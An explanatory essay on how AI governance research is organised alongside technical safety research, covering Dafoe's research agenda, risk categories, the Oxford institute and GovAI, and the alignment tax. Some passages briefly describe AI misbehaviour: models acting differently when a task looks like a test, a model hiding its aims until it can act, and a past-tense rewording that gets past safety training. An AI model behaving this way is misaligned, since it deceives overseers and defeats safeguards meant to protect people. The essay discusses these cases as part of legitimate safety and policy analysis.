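# How AI governance research is organised alongside technical AI safety

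## What technical safety research and governance research each study

Technical safety researchers and governance researchers both study the harm that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do and ways to prevent it. Technical safety researchers study how to build, test and monitor AI systems so that they do what people intend and do not cause serious harm. Governance researchers study the institutions, incentives, rules and politics that decide how people build and use those systems. For example, a safety researcher might look for a way to train a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. A governance researcher might ask what would get every company with a chatbot to apply that training, including a company that is behind its rivals and short of time.

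The usual dividing line comes from Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), an Oxford research agenda that became a founding document of the governance field. It says safety deals with "the technical questions of how AI is built", and governance with "the institutions and contexts in which AI is built and used". A footnote adds that the two can serve as exclusive and exhaustive categories, so that any work needed to build beneficial AI falls under one or the other. Some work doesn't fit neatly into either category, though. For example, engineers would have to invent a method for outsiders to check how much computing power a company used to train a model, but its main use would be to enforce a rule. Researchers call such work technical AI governance.

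Alignment, the best-known part of technical safety, means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a system against a measurable score that is only a stand-in for what they want. Dafoe mentions a boat-racing program that collected its reward by driving in circles. Other safety researchers try to make systems withstand deliberate attack, to find out what goes on inside them, or to limit what a system can do in case its goals turn out wrong.

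Governance research covers more than law. Dafoe explains its parts by comparing it to building a city. Building one requires knowing the price and strength of steel, which correspond to the technical possibilities and limits of AI. It also requires understanding the politics, meaning what developers, residents and businesses each want and how their aims might conflict, and working out which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the city a good one. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, instead sorts research by whether it clarifies the problem, identifies who could act and by what means, or proposes a policy.

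Governance researchers need an estimate that only technical researchers can supply of the safety cost, which is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. (Many researchers call it the alignment tax.) Dafoe sets out a range of views. If safety is easy, preventing catastrophe costs perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of what it costs to develop the system. On a middle view the figure is 10 to 100 per cent, and on a pessimistic one it is more than 100 per cent. These ranges are rough and not based on measurements, but which one is right matters a good deal for governance. If the safety cost is low and a small lead in performance is not worth much, the world can manage without radical new institutions. If the cost is high and a small lead is very valuable, the governance problem becomes far harder.

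### One model from training to monitoring

The easiest way to tell technical safety research from governance research is to follow one AI system from development through use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides this process into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring and updating the finished product. It has no separate stage for testing, because developers go back and forth between training a model and testing it. Here, testing and the decision to release each have their own stage.

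To build a new model, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) collects text and images from across the internet. Its staff train the model on this material using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, then refine it by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. One technical question is how to write a training objective that captures what the company wants. Much of the training teaches the model to predict the next word in a text, which overlaps only partly with being accurate and helpful. One governance question, which bears directly on safety, is what outsiders should be entitled to know about the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, but a regulator who cannot see the data cannot tell whether the company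 filtered anything.

Both fields also study evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Technical researchers study whether a test result predicts behaviour elsewhere, which it often does not. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Governance researchers study who should do the testing and how much access to the model they should have. Outside testers with little access miss faults, while the developer has full access but may lose customers with every extra week of testing.

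The company then has to decide whether and how to release the model. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to a few vetted customers, open it to the public through an online service, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Many frontier developers now have a safety framework for this decision, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

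Before a system is released, technical safety researchers ask whether the evidence shows that it is safe enough for its intended use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks, describes two ways a developer can argue that a model is safe from misuse. The developer can show that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If it cannot, it can show that the model's safeguards withstand attacks by a "red team" of testers, although Shah and colleagues say that more research is needed on how such results relate to the overall risk. Governance researchers ask how much risk is acceptable and who should decide. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's own answer before release.

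Once people use a model, they give it inputs that no tester thought of. Researchers have got past a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, so one technical question is how to build safeguards that still work when a request is reworded. A governance question is who should pay for the harm when those safeguards fail. One company may have trained the model, a second built an application on it and a third offered that application to customers, and it is often hard to trace the harm to a particular design choice by any of them.

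Monitoring takes place while people are using the model. Technical researchers ask how to find the few conversations in which someone is seeking dangerous help among a very large number of ordinary ones. Shah and colleagues propose automatic classifiers, signals from inside the model, and manual checks. Governance researchers ask what the company must report when something goes wrong, and to whom. The earlier choice about release limits what anyone can do at this stage, because a company cannot recall weights it has published, and people can run them where nobody is monitoring.

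In this report, development means designing and training the system, before anyone outside the developer uses it. Deployment means putting the system to use, whether inside or outside the developer. A company whose engineers write code with a new model has deployed that model, even if no customer has seen it. Implementation means putting known safety measures into practice, and it can succeed or fail at any point in development or deployment. For example, if research finds that filtering training data makes a model safer, a company implements that result when it filters its own data.

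### Accident, misuse and structural risks

Researchers also classify the risks themselves, and for some years they commonly divided them into accidents and misuse. Accident risks come from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. Good alignment does not prevent misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

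In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that dividing risks into misuse and accidents is too narrow, because it directs attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the system or the system failed. They add a structural perspective, which covers the incentives and surroundings that made that step likely. Their historical example is the railways of 1914, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. Interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and on one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on a war that few had wanted.

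Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example concerns nuclear weapons. A state can wait in a crisis if it is confident that enough of its missiles and submarines would survive an attack to strike back. If AI made it much easier to process sensor data and locate those submarines, the state would lose that confidence and a reason to wait. It might escalate first even if its leaders wanted only to defend themselves, and the fighting that followed need not involve any AI. How plausible this is remains open, as they acknowledge, but it shows why a structural risk has no single person or system to fix. More careful engineering can help prevent accidents, and keeping a tool from criminals can help prevent misuse, but neither a more careful engineer nor a better-behaved model would reduce the pressure on the state. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what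 made the slope so steep than which event set the snow moving.

Structural causes also lie behind events that look like accidents. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. In the terms used above, this was a failure of implementation, because the car already had the safety measure. Within a country, laws, regulators and courts can change such pressures for all competitors at once. No authority can do this between countries, so states have to reach and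 enforce agreements among themselves.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the distinction to decide what their technical plan should cover. They split accidents into misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment is harm that an AI system causes knowingly and against its developer's intent (they take "knowingly" very broadly), while a mistake is harm that the system did not foresee. Their third category is misuse. The fourth, structural risk, covers harms that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out structural risks on the ground that they often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for a single developer to address. The types of risk therefore do not correspond neatly to technical and governance research. Much of the plan consists of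 technical defences against misuse, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and protecting their weights from theft, even though misuse may sound like a matter for the law.

People disagree about whether "structural" risk is a separate class of risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, presents it as a way of looking at any risk. On that view, the Uber crash was partly an accident and partly structural, and it makes no sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, made a related objection to the older pair of terms, arguing that talk of accidents suggests developers need only take more care, when their incentives push them to take less. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind plan, replied that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents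 and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no one in particular did anything wrong.

It is better to look for malice, incompetence and bad incentives together when explaining why a particular harm happened, since most cases involve more than one. But DeepMind's narrower category is more useful for deciding who should work on what, because it identifies the problems that a developer cannot solve by improving its own product.

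### Four kinds of organisation

Four kinds of organisation do research on these questions. The first is a single institute with a group for each field. In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford housed Dafoe's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Dafoe also listed the institute among the places doing technical safety work. The second is a separate institute, which the Centre for the Governance of AI has since become. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also on Dafoe's list, is another, though it began with technical safety work and came to governance later.

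The third is a team inside an AI company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all employed people to work on governance as well as safety, and Dafoe is now a co-author of DeepMind's technical plan. The fourth is a unit of government, such as the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff helped run the secretariat for the report by Bengio and colleagues.

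## Oxford: from the Future of Humanity Institute to the Centre for the Governance of AI

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford took on technical safety researchers from 2011 and governance researchers from 2017, and housed both until the governance group left in 2021. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, but the governance group still exists. Much of what outsiders know about the institute comes from its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, who worked there from January 2006 until it closed, warns that his account "will not be unbiased, nor complete".

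### From human enhancement to AI safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year. A small part of the gift was enough to employ a few people for three years, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on the institute (Ough, 2025). Bostrom had three salaried researchers at first. They worked mostly on the ethics of improving human abilities rather than AI, partly because a European Union grant paid for it. Sandberg admits that they sometimes took on less relevant topics for the money.

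AI became a main subject at the institute through a book that Bostrom began in 2009. The book was about existential risks, meaning risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but the chapter on AI outgrew all the others and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines far more intelligent than people. While Bostrom was writing it, the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

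Much of the early safety work was theoretical. Armstrong and his colleagues asked whether people could keep a powerful system isolated and use it only to answer questions, and how to design a system so that its operators could safely interrupt it. Later researchers tried to get machines to learn human values by observing people. Staff also began presenting papers at AI conferences, partly because many AI researchers doubted that safety work involved any real science. The work gradually became more practical. Ough notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at the institute before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, which every major chatbot now depends on, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

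### Adding governance

Some researchers were thinking about the politics of AI before the institute had a governance team. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race in which AI projects give up safety for speed, and in 2016 the institute started a small centre for research on AI strategy. The governance team came from political science. Allan Dafoe's Global Politics of AI Research Group began at Yale in 2016. Dafoe joined the institute in 2017 and set up the Governance of AI Program there. In 2018 he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which replaced the Program within the institute.

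This sequence explains why sources disagree about when the Centre began. GovAI, as the Centre calls itself, gives 2018 on its website and lists the Program and the Yale group as predecessors. Sandberg starts with the Program in 2017 and doesn't mention the name change a year later. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts from the Yale group and puts the founding "ten years ago". Put most simply, governance research began at the institute in 2017, and the Centre has had its present name since 2018.

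Sandberg writes that staff added governance to safety partly because they came to think that even a complete technical solution might not be enough, since getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was "an entirely separate set of problems". He wrote this seven years after the event, but Dafoe's 2018 research agenda partly supports his account. Dafoe wrote there that AI with the wrong goals is probably much more dangerous if companies and countries are racing, because safety measures take time and money to develop and put into practice.

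But Dafoe listed three sources of catastrophe besides AI with the wrong goals. One was a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, because it had automated weapons and could watch everyone. Another was that AI could lead a great power to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until nobody could manage it. The third was a slow loss of whatever people care about, as competition forced everyone to sacrifice it for power and wealth. Good alignment would not remove any of them. Governance research at Oxford was therefore never just a way of getting safety research applied, although Sandberg's summary might suggest otherwise.

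Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the Oxford institute, helped to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in which the Oxford institute took part, followed there in 2016. Sandberg calls the Oxford institute and the existential risk centre siblings. They shared a subject and sometimes people. Shahar Avin of the existential risk centre, for example, co-wrote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of an Oxford workshop.

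### The 2018 agenda

Dafoe finished a first draft of the agenda in July 2017 and a full version in August 2018. To explain why the subject is urgent, he asks readers to imagine a leading AI company that thinks a big push could give it superhuman ability in fields such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. The company does not know which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. The agenda collects questions that the company, governments and everyone else would want answered by then, and sorts them into three clusters.

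The first cluster, the technical landscape, covers what AI can do, what it requires and how fast it is improving. Researchers in this cluster try to measure and forecast progress. AI safety is the last of the cluster's three parts. Dafoe sets out what the safety problem is, how the field studies it and what the findings mean for governance. He asks governance researchers to understand how hard the problem is, not to solve it.

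The second cluster, AI politics, covers what companies, governments, researchers and the public are likely to do, given what each wants. The domestic questions concern inequality, surveillance, lost jobs and public opinion. The international ones concern trade and economic competition, military uses of AI, how a race between states might start, and how states could avoid or end one.

The third cluster, ideal governance, covers what people should aim for if they could cooperate: which values, which institutions, and which picture of a good future many different groups could support. It is the shortest part of the agenda, with about 4 pages against 19 for the technical landscape and 14 for politics. Dafoe's 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, added a fourth heading, policy, for turning long-term goals into steps that someone could take soon. One example was a "windfall clause",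 by which a company promises to share any profits above a very high threshold, say a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. The promise costs the company almost nothing at the time, because it will probably never earn that much.

The agenda also gives some idea of how much the two fields mixed. In it, Dafoe gives particular thanks to several people best known for technical work, including Leike, Owain Evans of the institute and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Evans and John Salvatier, who both published on technical safety, also worked with Dafoe and the political scientist Baobao Zhang on a survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace. The project suited the institute, which had both the technical knowledge and the social science that such a survey draws on. The median respondent put the chance that machines would be better than people at every task at about 10 per cent within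 ten years and about 25 per cent within twenty. Dafoe cautioned that these forecasts were not especially reliable, since people who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting.

People from the two fields also had informal contact. A January 2018 photograph in Sandberg shows Leike discussing AI safety with Avin and Ben Garfinkel, a governance researcher who now directs the Centre. This is good evidence that they talked to each other, but it is much harder to say whether the contact improved either kind of research.

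### Research as a product and research as field-building

In 2020 Dafoe argued that most of the value of governance research lies outside the research itself. He describes its influence in two stages. Researchers first build up what he calls assets, which later help someone such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state make an important decision well.

Dafoe's two models differ in what counts as an asset. In the product model, the asset is the answer to a particular question. Research on a Covid vaccine fits this model because its value lies mainly in producing a vaccine that works. In the field-building model, research is also valuable because the people who do it learn the subject, get to know each other, train newcomers and gain enough standing for decision-makers to listen to them. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research lies outside the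 product. For technical safety, he thought the product mattered more but still accounted for less than half of the value.

Dafoe's reason was that nobody can write a usable plan many years ahead for a problem such as the international control of AI. He compared this problem with the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need to control them. But the attempt to do so in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that Wells could not have foreseen, including who took part. The most serious plan relied on the technical brilliance of scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer. In Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that the world needs experts who are ready to adapt what they know when the moment comes.

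He thought researchers should still try to write good papers. Governments fund basic science on the merits of each project, even though much of the benefit comes from training scientists, and he thought governance research could work the same way. He also expected the product model to fit better as problems became more urgent and someone needed a written solution.

The 80 per cent was a guess by the head of a centre that trained researchers. One way to test it is to look at where those researchers went. By November 2025, Jade Leung, a member of the original Oxford team, had become chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Markus Anderljung, the Centre's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models. Dafoe went to Google DeepMind. According to GovAI,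 other alumni have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and research organisations such as RAND.

The Centre's fellowships are three-month placements in which newcomers carry out a supervised research project. GovAI reports that about 60 per cent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety. In a survey described in GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the average respondent thought the fellowship had brought their career forward by a year and increased their future impact by half.

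These results support Dafoe's general point, because people from a small Oxford group reached places where governments and companies make decisions about AI. They do not show how much the Centre contributed to this. About 18,000 people applied for fellowships in 2025 and GovAI took around 80 (its report gives both 74 and 81), fewer than one applicant in 200. Many people that promising would have found jobs in the field anyway, and former fellows are not well placed to judge what would have happened without the fellowship. A job in AI governance is also only a step towards the better decisions Dafoe wanted.

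The influence of people also can't be separated from the influence of papers as neatly as a percentage suggests. Leung and Anderljung were influential partly because of what they and their colleagues had published. Papers sometimes have large effects of their own. GovAI, for example, credits its research on "cooperative AI" with leading to a $15 million charitable foundation. Dafoe was probably right that training people matters a great deal, but there is no good reason to prefer 80 per cent to, say, 50.

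### Money and the quarrel with the university

Until 2016 most of the institute's money came from inside Oxford. About 60 per cent came from the school endowed by James Martin, and the rest came in equal parts from the insurer Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the second grant was at the time the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged. The institute grew to around 40 staff, and the governance group became its largest team.

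But a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent. The institute could hire only through the faculty, which had few administrators to process appointments, and in 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money at all. Even after the funder and the university had approved one small grant, staff exchanged 308 emails to get it paid into the institute's account.

A philosophy faculty was an awkward place for this kind of research. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. This must have especially hindered governance research, which needs political scientists, lawyers and economists. Because of the freeze, the institute eventually lost its lead researchers and many of its junior ones. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

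The university has said little about its reasons. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that he sent the university detailed questions and received only the statement it had issued when the institute closed. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Most of what is known about the university's complaints therefore comes from people who had worked at the institute.

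Some of the complaints were minor. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, saw a deeper conflict and told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

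Others blamed Bostrom's management. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. Sandberg concedes some of this. He says the institute failed to put enough effort into university politics and, as it grew, was too slow to replace the informal habits of a small group.

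Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed that the freeze was meant to throttle their work. They may be right, but a forgotten SIM card seems too minor a reason to freeze an institute for more than three years. The faculty more likely lost patience with an institute that had grown larger than the faculty, employed mostly non-philosophers and did work it did not much value. This is a guess without the faculty's account.

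### What independence changed

The Centre left Oxford in 2021, the year after the freeze began. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. He does not suggest that anyone thought governance research would be better off apart from safety research, so the split is better evidence about universities than about how the two fields should fit together.

After leaving Oxford, the Centre still had a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, a charity that gave it a legal home and handled much of its administration. It became fully independent in 2024, when it set up its own non-profits in the United States and Britain, each with its own staff and board. At the same time, the Centre turned its advisory board into a formal board of directors. Dafoe left the board, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then running an AI programme at Cambridge, soon joined it.

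The clearest change since then has been the Centre's growth. It had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, 30 at the end of that year and 40 at the end of 2025, which is as many as the whole Oxford institute had at its peak. Its spending almost doubled, from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025. In April 2025 it moved from Oxford to King's Cross in London to be closer to policymakers and to a larger pool of recruits. As an independent organisation, the Centre has had to hire its own staff for recruitment, personnel, offices and legal matters, but it can now decide for itself whom to employ and how quickly.

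GovAI no longer needs a faculty's permission to spend a grant, but it still depends on a few philanthropists, who could do it serious harm by withdrawing. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still among its funders. In its report for 2024, GovAI acknowledged that it relied on a relatively small number of donors and planned to hire a fundraiser to find more.

The Centre's research has become more practical than the 2018 agenda. One team studies how companies manage risk, including how outsiders could check whether a company is following its own safety framework. It has also examined policies that let a company relax its precautions when a competitor releases a similar model without them. Other researchers work on American policy, the design of regulation, the economic effects of AI, and rules for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as buying goods online.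 Ideal governance, the third cluster of the agenda, has no workstream of its own. The shift towards practical work roughly matches Dafoe's 2020 prediction that the product model would fit better once problems became urgent, although the Centre has also expanded its training programmes.

None of the main workstreams is research on alignment, but some of the work depends heavily on technical results. A second team studies how people might use AI to cause serious harm. Luca Righetti, who started it, looked at what a company's tests for dangerous biological knowledge imply about the real risk of an attack. He considered a case in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with an ordinary science degree who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. On his estimate, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15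 to 1 per cent, or about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. GovAI notes that eleven outside reviewers, six subject specialists and five skilled forecasters, arrived at similar median figures but were all very uncertain. A government could not decide whether to act from a test score alone, but it could at least weigh an estimate like this against the cost of a rule.

For 2026 the Centre planned to expand its research team by 25 to 50 per cent and take on around 100 fellows. It also planned to start research on how states use AI, including for military purposes, and on what happens when AI automates AI research. Some fellowships would go to people who want to work in communications, operations or fundraising, because GovAI had found the field short of them too.

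Governance research has also continued at Oxford, in the school that funded the institute's first years. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, lists Robert Trager as both co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Centre's lead on international governance. Toby Ord, a philosopher who spent many years at the Future of Humanity Institute, is a senior researcher at the Initiative and sits on the Centre's board.

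## Why solving the technical problem may not make deployment safe

The case for the Oxford researchers' view, that even a complete technical solution might not be enough, has five premises:

1. A safety method prevents a harm only if everyone who could cause that harm adopts it.
2. Adopting the method has a safety cost, in money, time or performance.
3. Competition punishes developers who pay this cost when their rivals do not.
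4. A system that does what its user wants will do harm if the user wants something harmful.
5. Some harms come from no single system, so making each system safe does not prevent them.

The premise about adoption matters most when one careless developer could cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers could each do so, and that each independently has a 95 per cent chance of adopting the method. The chance that all ten adopt it is only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰), compared with about 86 per cent for three developers. Real companies copy one another, so their decisions are not fully independent, but a small chance of refusal adds up quickly across many developers. For lesser harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, partial adoption still helps because each developer that adopts a fix protects its own users.

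Developers may refuse to take safety measures because they pay for safety while other people get most of the benefit. Dafoe describes the risks from AI as externalities, meaning harms to people other than those responsible. A company that delays a product for three months of testing bears the whole cost of the delay, but it would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. If a rival does not wait, the careful company may also lose customers and investors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this competitive pressure mathematically.

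Misuse would remain a problem even if every developer adopted the method. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), in *AI governance challenges part 2*, notes that some abilities, such as deceiving users, are probably dangerous in themselves. The danger of general abilities such as reading and writing depends on how people use them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. A developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, but someone still has to decide what the model should refuse, and other developers have to train their models to refuse too.

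Dafoe's 2020 essay uses the combustion engine as an example of harm that comes from no single system. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare and climate change. These are hard to blame on any one careless or malicious person, and a safer engine would not have prevented them.

If the premises are true, a technical solution does not guarantee safe deployment. Deployment could still be safe, because safety might require only a tiny sacrifice or developers might accept a larger one. The premises also don't make technical research less important, since nobody can adopt a method that does not exist. They support governance itself, such as laws and agreements, more directly than they support research on governance, because whether more research would improve those laws is a separate question.

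### The alignment tax and the deployment problem

Paul Christiano, who helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, has written about the safety cost under its more common name, the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, and the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. The actual tax is probably between these extremes.

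Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. The first is to get developers to pay it, which is mostly governance work. According to the EA Forum's summary, this can mean persuading them one at a time or helping them to coordinate. The second is to reduce the tax, which is technical work. Researchers can do this by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align or by making other kinds easier to align.

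*AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) charts everything that has to go right with AI. Rohin Shah noted that policy work appears in two places on the chart, once to help the world accept the alignment tax (the extra effort or lost performance involved in making AI aligned) and once to help it cope with the effects of AI, aligned or not. One policy can do both. When people worried about the release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, researchers developed ways to detect machine-written text and began to coordinate on when to hold a model back.

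In an interview while he worked at OpenAI, Christiano guessed that without competition the problem might be about a third as large, since people would still want the wealth from AI as soon as possible. He also thought that the outcome depended more on how people behave than on how much technical research they do in advance. That may be a reason to work on governance, although he added that behaviour is much harder to change. Increasing technical research by 10 per cent would take very few resources, while a similar change in behaviour would be an enormous project.

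Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, separates the alignment problem from the "deployment problem" of how to stop anyone in the world from deploying a dangerous system once people know how to make safe ones. He compares the deployment problem to a race through a minefield in which one mine could kill all the runners. A careful company may set off a mine if it moves too fast, but if it moves too slowly, a careless company may get ahead and set one off.

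Karnofsky argues that careful developers and governments must together be strong enough to contain the careless ones. He wants them to measure and demonstrate the dangers, protect their models from theft, make deals that slow the race, and watch for dangerous projects worldwide. He also wants them to deploy safe systems quickly to help with defence, for instance by finding and repairing security holes before an attacker uses them. Even if safety added only about 10 per cent to the effort of building a system, he would still worry, because many groups might try to build one without that extra effort.

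Dafoe also asks who should control a superintelligent system that works as intended, and how they should share what it produces. He compares answering this question to writing a constitution. A company could solve both of Karnofsky's problems without answering it, since a safe system might give its owner more power than anyone should have.

### Whether good institutions would be enough

In 2018, Dafoe made the much stronger claim that good institutions, in which he included norms and political arrangements, are "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. Without them, he thought, doing so might take a "technical miracle".

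Whether new institutions are necessary depends partly on how much developers must give up to make AI safe. Dafoe notes that some people expect companies to make AI safe for the same reason that builders do not want their bridges to fall down. Others expect companies to learn from a few accidents, as customers complain, victims sue and governments respond. (This works only if recoverable accidents come before an unrecoverable one.) A third group thinks that humanity will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. If any of them is right, the world may not need new institutions to prevent accidents, although it will still rely on old ones such as courts. But three of the four catastrophes Dafoe lists, including great-power war and a permanent dictatorship, do not depend on misaligned AI, and preventing those seems hard without institutions.

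The claim that institutions are sufficient is more doubtful. Without a technical solution, institutions could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI only by stopping everyone from building the dangerous systems. That might work for a time, but the world would lose whatever good those systems could have done. The ban would also have to hold as chips and training methods improved, and inspectors would need technical ways to find secret projects. Karnofsky imagines governments enforcing such limits with sanctions, cyberattacks or even military force, which carry serious risks.

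Even if the right institutions would fund the missing research and wait for it to succeed, there may be no solution to find. If "the right institutions" means whatever institutions would produce a good outcome, Dafoe's claim is true by definition and not very informative. A more defensible version is that good institutions can greatly reduce the risks and give technical researchers more time, but cannot replace the results of that research if people want to use powerful AI safely.

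### Objections to the argument

One objection is that a cheap enough solution would spread without help from governance, because companies want products that do what they are supposed to do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good precedent. Companies adopted it because it made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for institutions that fund alignment work, likewise treats alignment as important for both commerce and safety.

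Karnofsky replies that making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it safe enough to trust with great power. A developer can penalise bad behaviour until it no longer sees any, and customers will be satisfied. But the system might have learned to hide its aims until it has a chance to act on them, and checking for that could require methods that customers have no reason to pay for. The objection is therefore strongest for faults that users notice and dislike, and it doesn't apply to misuse, because malicious users are customers too.

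Another objection is that persuading a few companies would be enough, because only a few can train the most capable models. This has some force, as the difference between 60 and 86 per cent in the earlier example suggests. But persuading even three companies to accept a large cost is a governance problem, and the number of companies that matter may not stay small. Christiano expects the first developers of very powerful AI to have little breathing room, because others will have systems almost as good. Persuading the leaders would then be enough only if they used their lead to protect everyone from later developers' systems.

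Some developers may not want to be careful in the first place. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky says he does not think everyone in the AI race wishes they could slow down. He therefore rejects the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that everyone slowed down but does better by racing whatever the others do. His earlier writing used a pair of companies in this position as an example. If he is right, an agreement among companies would do less than the usual argument suggests, because some would not want to sign it. The case for laws would be stronger, because a law does not need every company's consent.

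The most serious objection to relying on governance is that a legislature can order companies to align their models, but companies cannot comply if nobody knows how. Rules can still require companies to test models, report accidents and keep a dangerous model off the market until someone finds a solution. They can also encourage companies to look for one. CFG argues that making developers liable for harm would give them a reason to work on safety before adding new abilities. Its example is California's Senate Bill 1047, which proposed penalties of up to 30 per cent of a model's development cost, but which the governor vetoed in 2024. Liability is a good incentive where a court can recognise the harm and the developer can afford to pay for it, but a poor one for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave no court to hear the case.

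### When the two kinds of work replace or need each other

Dafoe says that work on safety and work on managing competition are sometimes substitutes, where progress in one makes the other less necessary, and sometimes complements, where progress in one makes the other more useful.

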